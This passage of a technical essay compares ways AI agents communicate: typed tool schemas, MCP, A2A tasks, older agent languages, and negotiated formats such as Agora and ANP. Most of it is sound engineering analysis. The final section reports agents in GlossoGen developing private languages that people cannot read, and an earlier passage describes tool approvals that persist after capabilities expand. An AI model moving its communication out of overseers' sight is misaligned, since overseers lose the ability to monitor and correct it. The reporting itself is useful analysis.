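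The remedy is to let the model write a program that makes the calls. Software turns each tool's schema into a function, the model writes a script that uses the functions, and the script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to everything outside it. Only what the script prints goes back to the model. Suppose the traveller could fly on any day in May, and the airline's agent offers quotes through a tool called `quote_change`:

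```python
dates = [f"2027-05-{day:02d}" for day in range(1, 32)]
quotes = await asyncio.gather(*[
    quote_change(booking="K7Q2MD", new_date=d) for d in dates])
affordable = [q for q in quotes
    if q["status"] == "quoted" and q["extra_usd_cents"] <= 12000]
print(sorted(affordable, key=lambda q: q["extra_usd_cents"])[:3])
```

The script collects 31 quotes, and the model reads at most three. The quotes could come from a database, an agent, or 31 agents working at once behind `quote_change`. Perhaps the best practical argument for typed outputs is that code can filter them. The script can compare `extra_usd_cents` with 12000, but if the quotes were paragraphs about fares, a model would have to read all 31.

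Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that programmatic tool calling cut average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on a test of internal knowledge retrieval rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5%. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes the same technique with JavaScript. Some reported savings are much larger, such as those in Carey's *Code Mode* for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, but they come from a different source.

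| Account | Tokens before | Tokens after | What the model no longer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research tasks | 43,588 | 27,297 | Intermediate results |
| Anthropic, tool search without code | about 77,000 | about 8,700 | Definitions of unused tools |
| Anthropic, tools as files of code | 150,000 | 2,000 | Definitions of unused tools |
| Carey, Cloudflare's whole interface | 1.17 million | about 1,000 | Definitions of over 2,500 operations |

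The last three rows measure the effect of letting a model look up definitions as it needs them, and the second row shows that this doesn't require code. Only the first row measures the effect of keeping intermediate results away from the model, and its figure is a company's average for its own product on tasks that suit the method.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 models on 309 tasks from a benchmark that scores whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Eleven did at least as well with code as with JSON calls. The other three, all from OpenAI, did far worse with code because they wrote a backslash and an "n" where the script needed a new line, which crashed the script. Across all 14 models, JSON averaged 78.6% and code 77.0%. Without those three, code averaged 82.3% and JSON 78.0%. Code's advantage was clearer on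 long lists of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 could make up to 70 JSON calls in one step but never 100, whereas with code it completed all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol could do 100 either way.

Code saved tokens only above about 26 calls, because the instructions for writing it are long. At 30 calls, Patel and colleagues counted 3,380 tokens for code and 3,559 for JSON, so code would save few tokens on 31 quotes for May. However, the functions in this benchmark just return their own arguments, so there were no bulky results to keep out of the context. With real results, the saving would probably start at fewer calls. The benchmark's design also overstates code's performance in the tests where one call depends on the last. Asked for the perimeter of a square whose side is the circumference of a circle, the model worked out the circumference itself and put it in the script, which it could not do with a fare.

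Running a model's code also adds requirements that direct calls avoid. Anthropic lists a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring. Some validation also happens later. Cloudflare's two tools each accept a single text field containing JavaScript, so their schemas would accept any script. A wrong argument shows up only when the script runs, perhaps after earlier lines have changed something.

### When the schema changes

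Evidence supports the complaint that typed interfaces break. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed 515 MCP servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Liu and colleagues then had a model make similar changes to 123 servers and tested 12 models on 201 tasks with both the old and new tools. With the new tools, task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

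This evidence supports prose interfaces less than it appears to. The agents received current definitions at the start of each task, so they weren't working from outdated ones. Their planning and reasoning errors rose by about a third, which suggests that they understood the altered tools less well. Some of the alterations were to the prose descriptions, and removing redundant tools or parameters did almost no harm. Nobody ran the same tasks through a prose interface, where the caller would also have to learn about any change in what a service does.

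An agent that reads the schema before each call can handle the airline's switch to separate fields for amount and currency, because it sees both fields and fills them in. The switch breaks software with the old field hard-coded. MCP helps a little, because each list of tools comes with a time for which it stays fresh, and servers can announce changes. Its policy of giving at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature covers only the protocol's own features, so an airline may still redesign `change_flight` without notice.

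An interface change can do more harm when it causes no errors. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes two versions of GitHub's MCP server that both accept a request to create a code repository with only a name specified. Version 1.3 creates a public repository, while version 1.4 creates a private one. If an agent prepares the call for 1.4 and the operator then rolls the server back to 1.3, the call still passes every validator but makes the agent's code public. Both versions kept the repository private when the request included `private: true`. This is a good reason to require a field, as the flight schema does, whenever money or access depends on it.

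An update can also expand what a tool does after a user has approved it. Suppose the traveller has approved `change_flight`, and the airline then adds an option to cancel the booking for a refund. According to *SchemaCaps* (2026), the code editor VS Code identifies an approved tool by its name, so the approval would still apply. Asking again whenever a definition changes would fix this, but in *SchemaCaps*' data it would have meant 2,004 new approvals, 807 of them for changes to only a title or description. Skipping approval for those changes would be a mistake with the flight tool, because only the description of `max_extra_usd_cents` says that the limit includes taxes.

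### Needs that fit no field

Suppose the traveller walks with a stick and needs at least ninety minutes between flights, but the schema has no field for this. If the traveller's agent adds one anyway, the airline's validator rejects the request, which at least shows the agent that the airline can't take the instruction. With a looser schema, the airline's software might accept the field and ignore it, and a model reading prose might confirm a long connection that its booking system can't guarantee. But a clear refusal doesn't get the traveller a suitable flight. The agent could request several itineraries and choose among them, or the airline could add a field, though that would mostly help later travellers.

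Even when a schema has the necessary fields, it may not show how to use them. Anthropic gives the example of a support-ticket tool whose schema doesn't specify the format of due dates or user IDs, or when to include contact details. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. A stricter schema would have solved part of the problem, because this one accepts any text as a due date and a pattern could have enforced a format. But a pattern can't specify when a ticket is serious enough to need a phone number.

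Designers usually add a free-text field called `notes` for whatever the typed fields can't express, but this brings back the ambiguity of prose. The traveller's agent might set the limit to 12000 and add in the notes that the traveller "would pay a bit more for a morning flight". If the airline's software enforces the number, the traveller can't be charged more than the limit, but the airline's model may waste time on flights that the software will reject. If the software leaves the decision to the model, the model can exceed the limit. The contract therefore has to state whether the number or the note prevails.

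Typed fields still rely on prose, because their descriptions are prose that validators don't check. The schema above leaves it as unclear as a letter would whether "taxes" covers an airport's departure charge. But there is less wording to get right, because all agents share the schema's one description of the limit, whereas with prose requests each agent writes its own. Once the airline adds "and airport charges" to that description, every agent that fetches the definition again will read the same rule.

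## The case for a standard envelope with free content

A traveller's agent that changes a flight may also have to move a hotel booking and a hire car. Each company will want different details, but the agent needs the same few facts from all three: who sent a reply, which request it answers, and whether the work is finished, in progress or waiting for something. The middle position standardises these facts in an envelope and leaves the payload to the agents. Since the envelope contains nothing about flights, nobody has to revise it when an airline splits its price field in two.

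### KQML and FIPA-ACL

The idea is older than language models. In the early 1990s, researchers in the Knowledge Sharing Effort, an American research programme, designed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). Finin, Fritzson and colleagues set it out in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (1994). Each message opens with a speech act, a word for what the sender is doing by sending it, such as asking or telling. In KQML, a question about the cost of changing the flight might look like this:

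```lisp
(ask-one
  :sender     traveller-agent
  :receiver   airline-agent
  :reply-with q1
  :language   Prolog
  :ontology   air-fares
  :content    "change_fee(k7q2md, Fee)")
```

The airline's agent would answer with a `tell` message marked `:in-reply-to q1`. Software could deliver both messages and match the answer to the question without reading the content, which could be in any language the two agents shared.

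The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, used the same design for its Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL). The 2002 standard has 22 speech acts, including `request`, `inform` and `refuse`. An agent that refuses must give a reason.

Both languages needed shared ontologies, which are formal definitions of the terms in a subject and the relations between them. The receiver was an ordinary program, so it could not interpret `change_fee` unless its programmer had built in a definition. If the traveller's programmer included taxes in the fee and the airline's did not, the agents would exchange correct messages about two different sums. The envelope named the ontology, but somebody still had to write one for air fares and persuade both sides to use it.

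The speech acts caused a different dispute. KQML's designers at first defined them only informally, and groups implemented them in incompatible ways. FIPA's *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) was stricter and defined each act by what the agents believe. Agent i may inform agent j of φ only if

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Here Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that j thinks one of them more likely without being certain. So an airline's agent that informs the traveller's agent of a free seat must believe the seat is free and must not believe that the traveller's agent already has a view on it.

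To check whether an agent obeys this rule, you have to know what it believes. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody knew how to determine this for an arbitrary program, even with access to its code, which companies usually don't have for each other's agents. Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*, wanted meaning to rest on public facts instead, such as the obligations a sender takes on. On that view, an airline that reports a free seat has made a commitment, and an outsider with a copy of the messages can judge whether the airline kept it.

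Language models have greatly reduced the first of these difficulties. The airline's model can interpret "change fee" without a formal definition, though it may still count the taxes differently. But its beliefs are no easier to determine from outside than those of a 1990s program.

### The objects in A2A

A2A, Google's delegation standard, is now the main example of the middle position. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* starts with the agent card, a JSON file that the airline publishes at a fixed web address. The card lists the agent's name, network addresses, accepted protocol versions, login methods, and skills, which are the kinds of work the agent offers, such as changing a booking.

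The traveller's agent reads the card and sends a message made of one or more parts. Each part holds exactly one of four things: text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data in JSON. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* describes two ways to answer. For a quick question, the airline's agent can reply with a single message. For longer work, it opens a task with its own identifier and a state that changes as the work goes on. The result comes back as an artifact, which is also made of parts.

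| Object | Typed by the specification | Left to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Addresses, protocol versions, login methods, optional features | Description of the agent |
| Skill | Identifier, accepted media types | Description, tags, example requests |
| Message | Identifier, sender's role, links to tasks | Everything in the parts |
| Part | Text, bytes, link or data; media type | Wording of the text, fields in the data |
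| Task | Identifier, state, time of last change | Wording of the status message |
| Artifact | Identifier, list of parts | Name, description, content |

The envelope no longer specifies the speech act. A message's `role` records only whether the client or the serving agent sent it, so software can't tell from the envelope whether a text is a request, a correction or a complaint. The task states convey some of this information. `TASK_STATE_REJECTED` resembles FIPA's `refuse`, and `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` resembles a question, but only the serving agent can set them.

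These states describe the task rather than any agent's beliefs, which brings A2A closer to what Singh wanted. The traveller's agent can check a "completed" status against the booking itself. However, the protocol has no field for what counts as completion, so the airline's agent decides when it has succeeded.

### What a skill can declare

A skill in version 1.0 cannot declare a field-level schema. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the same objects, lists eight fields for a skill: an identifier, a name, a description, tags, example prompts, input media types, output media types and security requirements. A media type is a label for a format, such as `application/json` or `image/png`. The airline can therefore declare that it accepts JSON, but not that the JSON must contain a booking code and a date. FIPA-ACL had separate fields for the content's language and its ontology,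 and a media type roughly covers only the language field.

A caller relying on the specification's own sample card would have to guess parts of the JSON it sends. The card describes an invented route planner with two skills. The first accepts text or JSON, and its examples include a sentence asking for a route without tolls and a JSON object with the preference `avoid_ferries`. A caller who wants to avoid tolls in JSON might try `avoid_tolls`, but nothing on the card confirms that the planner supports it. The second skill draws maps and accepts only JSON, but both of its examples are English sentences, so the caller would have to guess every field name.

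Some developers have added the missing schema fields themselves. In PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, *A2AAgentSkill* gives each skill optional fields for input and output schemas. Those fields aren't in the standard, and the specification advises software to ignore any field it doesn't recognise, so a caller built with different tools would probably ignore them.

The official route is an extension, an addition to the protocol identified by its own web address. Airlines could agree on a flight-change extension with the seven fields from the schema in the last section, and each airline would declare it on its card. If an airline made the extension mandatory, clients that didn't support it would get an error and could no longer connect. If the extension were optional, the airline's agent would still have to handle prose from those clients. An extension therefore works well for parties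 that have already agreed on a typed contract.

A client that wants a typed reply has a similar problem. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for a list of its open IT tickets and attaches a schema for the ticket number and description. It puts the schema in the part's free-form metadata, and the core protocol doesn't require the agent to follow the schema. The agent in the example does follow it, but returns the JSON as a string inside a text part. Checking the reply against A2A's own definitions would confirm only that the part contains text, so the client has to parse the string and validate the JSON separately.

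### The flight change as a task

Suppose the traveller's agent sends the airline the same prose request as before, in a text part. The airline's server creates a task and marks it `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED`, then `TASK_STATE_WORKING` once the agent starts looking for seats. It finds one for $115 plus $14 in taxes. The agent can't tell whether that is within the limit, so it pauses the task:

```json
{
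  "task": {
    "id": "task-58",
    "contextId": "trip-9",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "msg-2",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{
          "text": "The change costs $115 plus $14 in taxes. Does the $120 limit include taxes?"
        }]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Any A2A client can react to the state without a model, for instance by alerting the traveller, but understanding the question requires a model or a person. The traveller's agent finds out that the limit does include taxes but that the traveller will pay $129 for this seat. It sends this answer with the identifier `task-58`, and the airline's agent resumes work. After changing the booking, the airline's agent attaches the itinerary as an artifact and marks the task `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. The task then accepts no more messages. If the traveller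 changes plans again, their agent must open a new task, which can share the identifier `trip-9` so that the airline can connect the two.

The pause gives an agent a standard way to ask for missing information, but whether it asks or guesses depends on the model. The state also doesn't list what is missing. In the specification's own example, a client asks an agent to book a flight, the agent asks for the two cities, and the client replies with San Francisco and New York. The example ends with no travel date given. MCP's forms, by contrast, specify each field's name and type. An A2A agent could send a similar form as structured data, but a client from another company might not be able to handle it.

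Another state, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, pauses a task until somebody supplies authorisation. A2A Protocol describes its use for credentials and for cases where a person must approve a destructive action. The traveller's agent can pass the request to whoever gave it the job, and the airline's agent may continue as soon as it receives the approval through another channel. Giving up a seat on a full flight might well count as destructive. A charge of $9 above the limit could fit either this state or the one for missing input, and airlines may reasonably choose differently.

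The final states leave a similar choice. If there are no seats on 4 May, an airline's agent could report a completed search with an empty result, a rejected task or a failed one. If airlines report this differently, a program that retries every failed task would repeat the search at one airline and stop at another. In the typed interface from the last section, `no_seats` and `seat_search_failed` were separate values that needed no interpretation.

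A lost reply is also a problem, because only the server can create a task's identifier. If the connection drops before the identifier arrives, the traveller's agent won't know which task to ask about. Ghumare notes that version 1.0 added an operation that lists a client's tasks, so the agent can look for the missing one. Resending the request without looking is riskier, because the airline's software is allowed, but not required, to use the message's identifier to recognise a repeat.

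The traveller's agent should also keep its own record of having accepted $129. The airline's agent decides which messages to store in the task's history, and under the specification a client must not rely on messages for anything critical.

### Version 1.0 and the break with 0.3

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. The version 1.0 specification was frozen on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes the move as protection against control by a single vendor. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), by November the stable release was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

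The move to version 1.0 is evidence against the stability of envelopes. In version 0.3, a text part looked like `{"kind": "text", "text": "Hello"}`. Version 1.0 removed the `kind` field, and software now works out a part's type from the name of the field that is present. It also renamed the state `working` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING` and replaced the card's single address with an ordered list of addresses, each with its own protocol version. These changes broke software that read the old fields, regardless of the messages' content. A language model could have done little to help, because ordinary code reads the envelope first.

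Some of the breaking changes are easy to miss. A client must state its version with every request, and a server treats a missing version as 0.3. Ghumare adds that servers used to accept an agent sending a quick message and then task updates in the same stream. Under 1.0 this raises an error at runtime, not when the developer installs the new library.

Developers could still support both versions, because an agent's card can offer both at once and give old and new clients each an address they can use. Updating the software libraries was the slow part. Microsoft had updated the A2A packages in its Agent Framework for .NET by late April, according to its *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026), but the JavaScript library did not reach 1.0 until 22 July, four months after the freeze. Vectara's undated documentation, *A2A Protocol*, describes agent cards in the 0.3 format. With a shared envelope, such a change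 happens once for everybody and has a version number. If every pair of companies had its own envelope, each pair would have to manage its own changes, though it could choose when to make them.

### How far A2A has spread

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April, up from more than 50 a year before. The project's August announcement gave the same figure. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, and the foundation reports production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. Neither announcement counts agents or tasks, and an organisation can support a standard without using it much. According to a caption in Rijo's article, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. That is a small group, but it suggests that the number of supporters overstates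 actual use.

A2A also has competitors. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several other agent protocols, including one for finding services that launched in the summer of 2026. Forrester analyst David Mooter, speaking of agent protocols in general, told Branscombe that organisations were in a "land grab", each trying to establish its own. There has been some consolidation, with IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merging into A2A in August 2025. But a standard envelope is most useful when nearly everyone uses the same one, and it is too early to assume that they will.

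Even A2A's supporters describe its scope differently. The April announcement describes it as having a "common semantic model", but in the same announcement Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls it "the syntactic layer" and hopes for richer semantics. For the payload, Muscariello's description fits the specification better, since A2A gives agents a shared definition of a paused task but not of a price limit.

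### Who agrees on the parameters

If ten travel agents and twenty airline agents, all built by different companies, needed a separate connection for each pair, developers would have to write up to 200. With A2A, each company implements the envelope once, for a total of thirty implementations, and a new airline can join without contacting anybody. Neither prose nor typed parameters would achieve this alone, because the sender of a message about booking K7Q2MD still needs a way to reach the airline and match its answer to the request.

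The envelope doesn't reduce the number of ways to misunderstand "$120 extra". Each of the twenty airlines may treat taxes, fees and vouchers differently, and each travel agent's model must work out the differences from skill descriptions and by asking questions. In the 1990s, two agents without a common ontology would have failed to communicate. Language models can usually make some progress without one, which makes free content far more practical than it was for KQML, but agents can now complete a task based on a wrong guess about taxes.

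Defenders of the middle position can reply that agreement on content should come later and from each industry, since a body that writes an agent protocol should not be defining air fares. Payments offer some support for this, as the Agent Payments Protocol, which extends A2A to transactions, has the backing of more than 60 organisations, according to the Linux Foundation. Advertising offers less support. Rijo reports that the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for that industry, rely mainly on MCP's typed tools and use the A2A envelope for conversational queries.

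An airline can make the same division today by describing the change as an MCP tool with required fields and letting its A2A agent discuss which flight would suit a traveller who walks with a stick. But it can't put those required fields on its A2A card in a form that every client will recognise.

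## The case for letting agents negotiate their own formats

The traveller's agent can't learn from an A2A card which fields a flight change requires, but the two agents could work those fields out between themselves. Programs have negotiated over work since at least 1980. At first they negotiated only who would do a task, and programmers decided in advance how to describe the task.

### Announce, bid, award

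The classic model is the Contract Net, which Smith designed for networks of processors that divide a large problem among themselves (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). A processor with a task to assign acts as the task's manager and broadcasts an announcement. Processors that can do the task send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it rates highest. The winner can split the task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself.

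In Smith's example, a network maps vehicle traffic, and a manager needs signals from sensors. The manager's announcement has four slots: a brief description of the task, the conditions for bidding (having a sensor and being in area A), the facts a bid must contain (position, and the name and type of each sensor), and a deadline. One processor replies with its position and three sensors, S1, S2 and T1, and the manager awards it a contract for S1 and S2. Sensor processors choose to bid to the nearest manager, and the manager selects bidders that cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors.

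Smith fixed the slots, a simple grammar for each one, and a few general terms such as TASK and TYPE. The programmer had to add terms specific to the subject, such as SENSOR, and write a template of procedures for each type of task. A processor that received an unfamiliar type of task could request the template for it but couldn't write one. However, Smith let a manager and its contractor exchange messages in a private language, marked with a special character, because this made the messages shorter and easier to process.

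Some recent systems still fix message formats in advance. In *LLM-X* (2026), LLM agents send calls for proposals, offers and acceptances, each with its own schema, and a gateway validates every message before delivering it. The agents can negotiate a price but can't change the fields used to express it.

Supporters of negotiated formats would let agents negotiate the fields too. Two agents start in prose, which needs no preparation. If the same kind of request keeps recurring, they agree on a format and let ordinary software handle those requests. When the format fails, they go back to prose. This suits a travel agency whose agent changes forty bookings a day with the same airline, while an agent for a traveller who changes one flight a year would only ever use prose.

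### Agora's protocol documents

Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a working system called Agora. They start from the Agent Communication Trilemma, a conflict between versatility, efficiency and portability. A versatile protocol carries many kinds of message, an efficient one costs little to run, and a portable one takes developers little effort to support. The Open Banking standard is portable because it keeps to a fixed set of well-known banking concepts, but agents can't use it to book a hotel. Prose is versatile, and any language model can read it without new code, but every message requires an expensive model call. Sander and colleagues also doubt that any single protocol will maximise all three properties.

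Agora saves money over many messages because cheap software handles the common requests and a model handles only the rare ones. It doesn't remove the conflict for any single message, and if every request were different, it would cost at least as much as communicating in prose.

When two agents agree on a format, they record it in a protocol document, a plain-text description of everything another agent needs in order to use the format. The document's identifier is its hash, a short code that software computes from the text. Changing one character of the text changes the hash, so no central body has to hand out names or version numbers. (Agora uses the hash function SHA-1. Researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, so a newer function would be safer.)

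Suppose the travel agency's agent sends the airline a flight change this way. The message has three fields: the hash of the document that describes the format, a list of places to download that document, and the body. The airline's software looks up the hash. If it has a routine for that format, the routine answers and no model has to run. Otherwise, the software downloads the document, checks that its hash matches, and gives the document and the message to a model. If the airline can't use the format, it replies "rejected". To write in prose instead, the agency's agent leaves the hash empty.

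Each side chooses how to handle messages. It can run routines written by people for widely used standards, have its model write routines for formats that recur often, and leave rarer messages to the model. The airline might use a routine for a format it receives a thousand times a day, while a small agency has its model fill in the same fields each time.

If a routine fails unexpectedly, the agents return to natural language. But many errors don't trigger this fallback. When the protocol document already covers an error, the reply has the status "success" and the error goes in the body. For example, the reply to a request for seats on 4 May has the status "success" even if there are none. The agents also have no reason to return to natural language if a routine parses a price incorrectly without crashing.

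### When a format pays for itself

Marro and colleagues demonstrate Agora with two agents called Alice and Bob. Alice manages bookings for guided tours of London and has to warn customers when heavy rain is likely. Bob provides forecasts. Alice first asks in prose for the weather on 27 September 2024, and Bob answers that it will be rainy, at 11°C, with 12 mm of precipitation. An exchange like this costs an average of $0.020 in model calls.

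As these costs add up, Alice looks for a suitable format that Bob already supports, finds none and proposes one. The request would contain a date and a location, and the reply a temperature, an amount of precipitation and a weather condition. Bob proposes adding the order of year, month and day, the units (degrees Celsius and millimetres) and four permitted conditions: "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" and "snowy". Alice accepts, and each agent's model writes a routine for its own side. The negotiation and the routines together cost $0.043.

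Let F be this one-off cost, p the cost of an exchange in prose, and r the cost of an exchange in the new format. The format has paid for itself after N exchanges if

N > F / (p − r)

Running a routine costs almost nothing, so r is close to zero. The weather format pays for itself on its third use, once N exceeds 0.043 / 0.020 = 2.15.

This calculation assumes that the negotiation succeeds and that the format then works every time. Suppose instead that the agents reach agreement with probability a, and that a message in the new format goes wrong with probability v and costs k to put right. The format then pays on average if

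N > F / (a(p − r − vk))

provided that the bracket is positive. If it isn't, the format never pays. At an agreement rate of 70% with no later errors, the weather format would pay from the fourth use. Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, uses a similar formula with a repair cost, but calculates it separately for each party, because two companies with different models and prices may not both gain from the same format.

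Errors matter more for the flight change than for the weather. Suppose the agreed format doesn't specify whether the price limit includes taxes, and the traveller pays $14 too much. At a saving of $0.020 per exchange, the mistake cancels the savings from 700 exchanges. If the new format causes such a mistake more than once in 700 exchanges, the agents should have stayed with prose.

Agents also have to decide when to negotiate without knowing how often a request will recur. A standard rule is to use prose until the total spent on it reaches F, then negotiate. If the routine costs almost nothing to run, an agent that follows this rule spends at most about twice what it would have spent had it known the number of requests in advance. Marro and colleagues used fixed thresholds in their larger demonstration. A client looked for an existing format after three exchanges with a server about the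 same type of task, and started a negotiation after five. A server asked to negotiate after ten prose exchanges across all clients.

### The 100-agent demonstration

In that demonstration, 85 assistant agents sent requests to 15 server agents that offered services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro and used two kinds of database. The agents could store protocol documents in three shared libraries, so an agent could use a format that others had negotiated. Some requests led to others. To deliver a meal, for instance, the restaurant's agent contacted a delivery service, whose agent checked the traffic with a third server.

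Marro and colleagues ran 1,000 queries in Agora and 1,000 in a network that used only prose. The prose network cost $36.23 and Agora cost $7.67, about a fifth as much. Of Agora's total, about $4.14 still went on prose, $1.69 on checking whether existing formats were suitable, $1.30 on writing routines and only $0.46 on negotiating. The cost gap was small at first and widened as the library of formats grew, so a longer run would have saved more. The set-up favoured this result, because each assistant made at most three types of request and a few assistants sent most of the traffic.

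The experiment did not measure whether the agents completed the tasks correctly. The paper's appendix reports that 8 of the 1,000 queries failed because Google's interface to Gemini did not respond, and that the prose network had such errors about as often. These figures don't cover wrong answers, such as a hotel booking with the wrong dates. Many of the tools, including one for sending a taxi, were simulated, and every task took a single round of communication. The experiment also did not include a comparison with typed interfaces written by people, which would have needed no negotiation and little prose.

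The models and prices date from 2024, when GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Lower prices since then reduce the savings but don't by themselves change the break-even point, because they lower the costs of negotiating and of prose alike. If both costs fell by 90%, the weather format would still recover its cost on the third use, but each use would save a fifth of a cent.

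### Joint tests in the Agent Network Protocol

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is an open standard for agents that belong to different organisations. According to Sander and colleagues, ANP and Agora are the only protocols of the nine in their sample that negotiate schemas while the agents run. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) places this negotiation in a layer between those for verifying identities and describing agents' services.

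To agree on a format for flight changes, the travel agency's agent would first state in prose what it needs, what it will supply and what it expects back, and suggest candidate formats. The airline's agent can accept one, refuse, or propose another, and the two continue until they agree or give up. Each side's model then writes code for the agreed format. The agents agree on test data and try out their programs together before using them for real bookings. If the airline's requirements change later, the agents repeat the process.

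Joint testing is a clear improvement on the weather format that Marro and colleagues describe, which has no such test. If the agency's code writes dollars where the airline's code expects cents, a test should expose the mismatch before anyone pays. But testing also raises F. Chang and colleagues accept that negotiation is slow, depends on how well models write code, and would be enormously expensive to repeat for every exchange, so they want agents to save the results and share them with others.

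Negotiation is optional, as *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) notes, so an airline can publish a fixed interface instead. The agents can also settle on an existing standard, and *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) gives Agora as an example.

### Tests of negotiated formats

Lee tested format negotiation directly in 2026, using pairs of small models with their reasoning switched off. The models bargained over a purchase with five terms, including the number of seats, the unit price and the level of support. Some pairs bargained in English, some first negotiated a compact format, and some received one Lee had prepared.

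The main pair, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed on a format in 121 of 135 dialogues. Across all three pairs, the models agreed in 285 of 405. They did worst when GPT-5.4 nano negotiated with a copy of itself, agreeing in only 31 of 135. Using the same model on both sides therefore doesn't guarantee easy agreement. None of the 285 formats matched Lee's, but they aren't necessarily wrong, since many formats could serve the same purchase.

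The main pair then completed a deal in only 9 of the 135 dialogues. There was 1 deal in 118 dialogues in English and none in 112 with the prepared format. In a third of the planned cases no acceptable deal existed, so walking away was correct, but the models usually walked away when one did exist too. The bargaining was too hard for these models, so the results don't show whether a negotiated format helps or harms the work.

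Dialogues in a negotiated format cost 52% as much as those in English, mostly because they ended sooner, after 10.8 turns on average against 17.6. Without caching (the model's provider storing text for cheaper reuse), each turn cost only about 5% less. Lee calculates that negotiating a format would pay for itself after 20 to 70 turns, depending on the party and on caching, which is more turns than the average English dialogue took.

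This result is compatible with Agora's third use, although the two look very different. Agora's routines replaced the model calls, while in Lee's bargaining a model still had to read every offer and decide how to respond. A negotiated format therefore saves a lot on a weather query, or on a flight change that software can process from start to finish, but little when agents are haggling over a fare.

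The saving may also go to only one side. When Claude Haiku 4.5 bargained with Qwen3.7 Flash, Haiku's side paid 20% less with a negotiated format and Qwen's side saved nothing. With 90% of earlier text cached, Qwen's side paid 7% more than in English. An airline in that position would have good reason to refuse a format that saved the travel agency money.

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark that includes both Agora and ANP, gave agents the same workflow and changed only the protocol that carried their messages. When three of eight agents were repeatedly shut down, A2A kept 98.85% of its earlier rate of finding answers, ANP 86.96% and Agora 81.29%. In another test, Agora averaged 13.14 seconds per request, against 9.66 for IBM's Agent Communication Protocol. These results are reasons to be careful about adopting the current software, but they don't show whether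 formats invented by agents for new tasks would be any good, because the agents didn't have to invent any.

### When both agents accept a bad format

Alice's model accepted the weather format as "simple and unambiguous", but the format leaves several things undefined. The precipitation figure covers the whole day, so 12 mm might fall before dawn and leave the tour dry. The temperature could be the day's highest, lowest or average. The format also defines no reply for an unknown place or a date beyond the forecast, so the model that writes Bob's routine has to invent one, and Alice's routine may not recognise it.

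Agreement between two models is weak evidence that a format is sound. In Lee's experiment, the second agent failed an opening check in 320 of the 405 dialogues, but the pair still agreed on a format in 206 of those. Lee also could not tell whether the models followed the formats they had agreed on, because each of the 285 formats would have needed its own checking program. Agents that negotiate formats in practice would need such a program too, and another model would probably have to write it.

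ANP's joint tests would catch many mistakes, but not one that both agents make. Suppose both assume that the traveller's $120 limit excludes taxes. They choose test data that fits this assumption, both programs pass, and the airline later charges $129. If the agents exchanged prose instead, the airline's agent might ask about taxes on any new request. Once they have written this assumption into code, the code repeats the mistake for every customer until somebody notices.

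Only a check from outside the negotiation can catch this. The travel agency could supply test cases from past bookings where it knows what the customer wanted, or have its own software compare the final charge with the customer's limit. The agents could also send one price request in fifty both in the agreed format and in prose, and investigate any difference. At Agora's 2024 prices, this duplication would add $0.0004 to the average exchange, a small part of the saving.

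### Private formats

Ten travel agencies and twenty airlines that negotiated in pairs could create 200 formats for the same flight change, each needing its own corrections. Sharing protocol documents reduces this problem, but in the 100-agent demonstration similar formats still arose independently in different parts of the network. Agents could work with the duplicates because the sender picked one and the receiver could read the document describing it. But searching for a suitable format cost more than three times as much as negotiating new ones. Chang and colleagues do not resolve how to give agents an economic reason to publish their formats and settle on common ones.

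Private formats can also become hard for people to read. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents in a simulated emergency had a limited message budget and could review their performance afterwards. Some of the more capable models developed non-English languages that people found inscrutable but new agents could learn. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes a similar pressure in a system that selects symbols by how many correct answers they help models produce per token, whether or not people can understand them.

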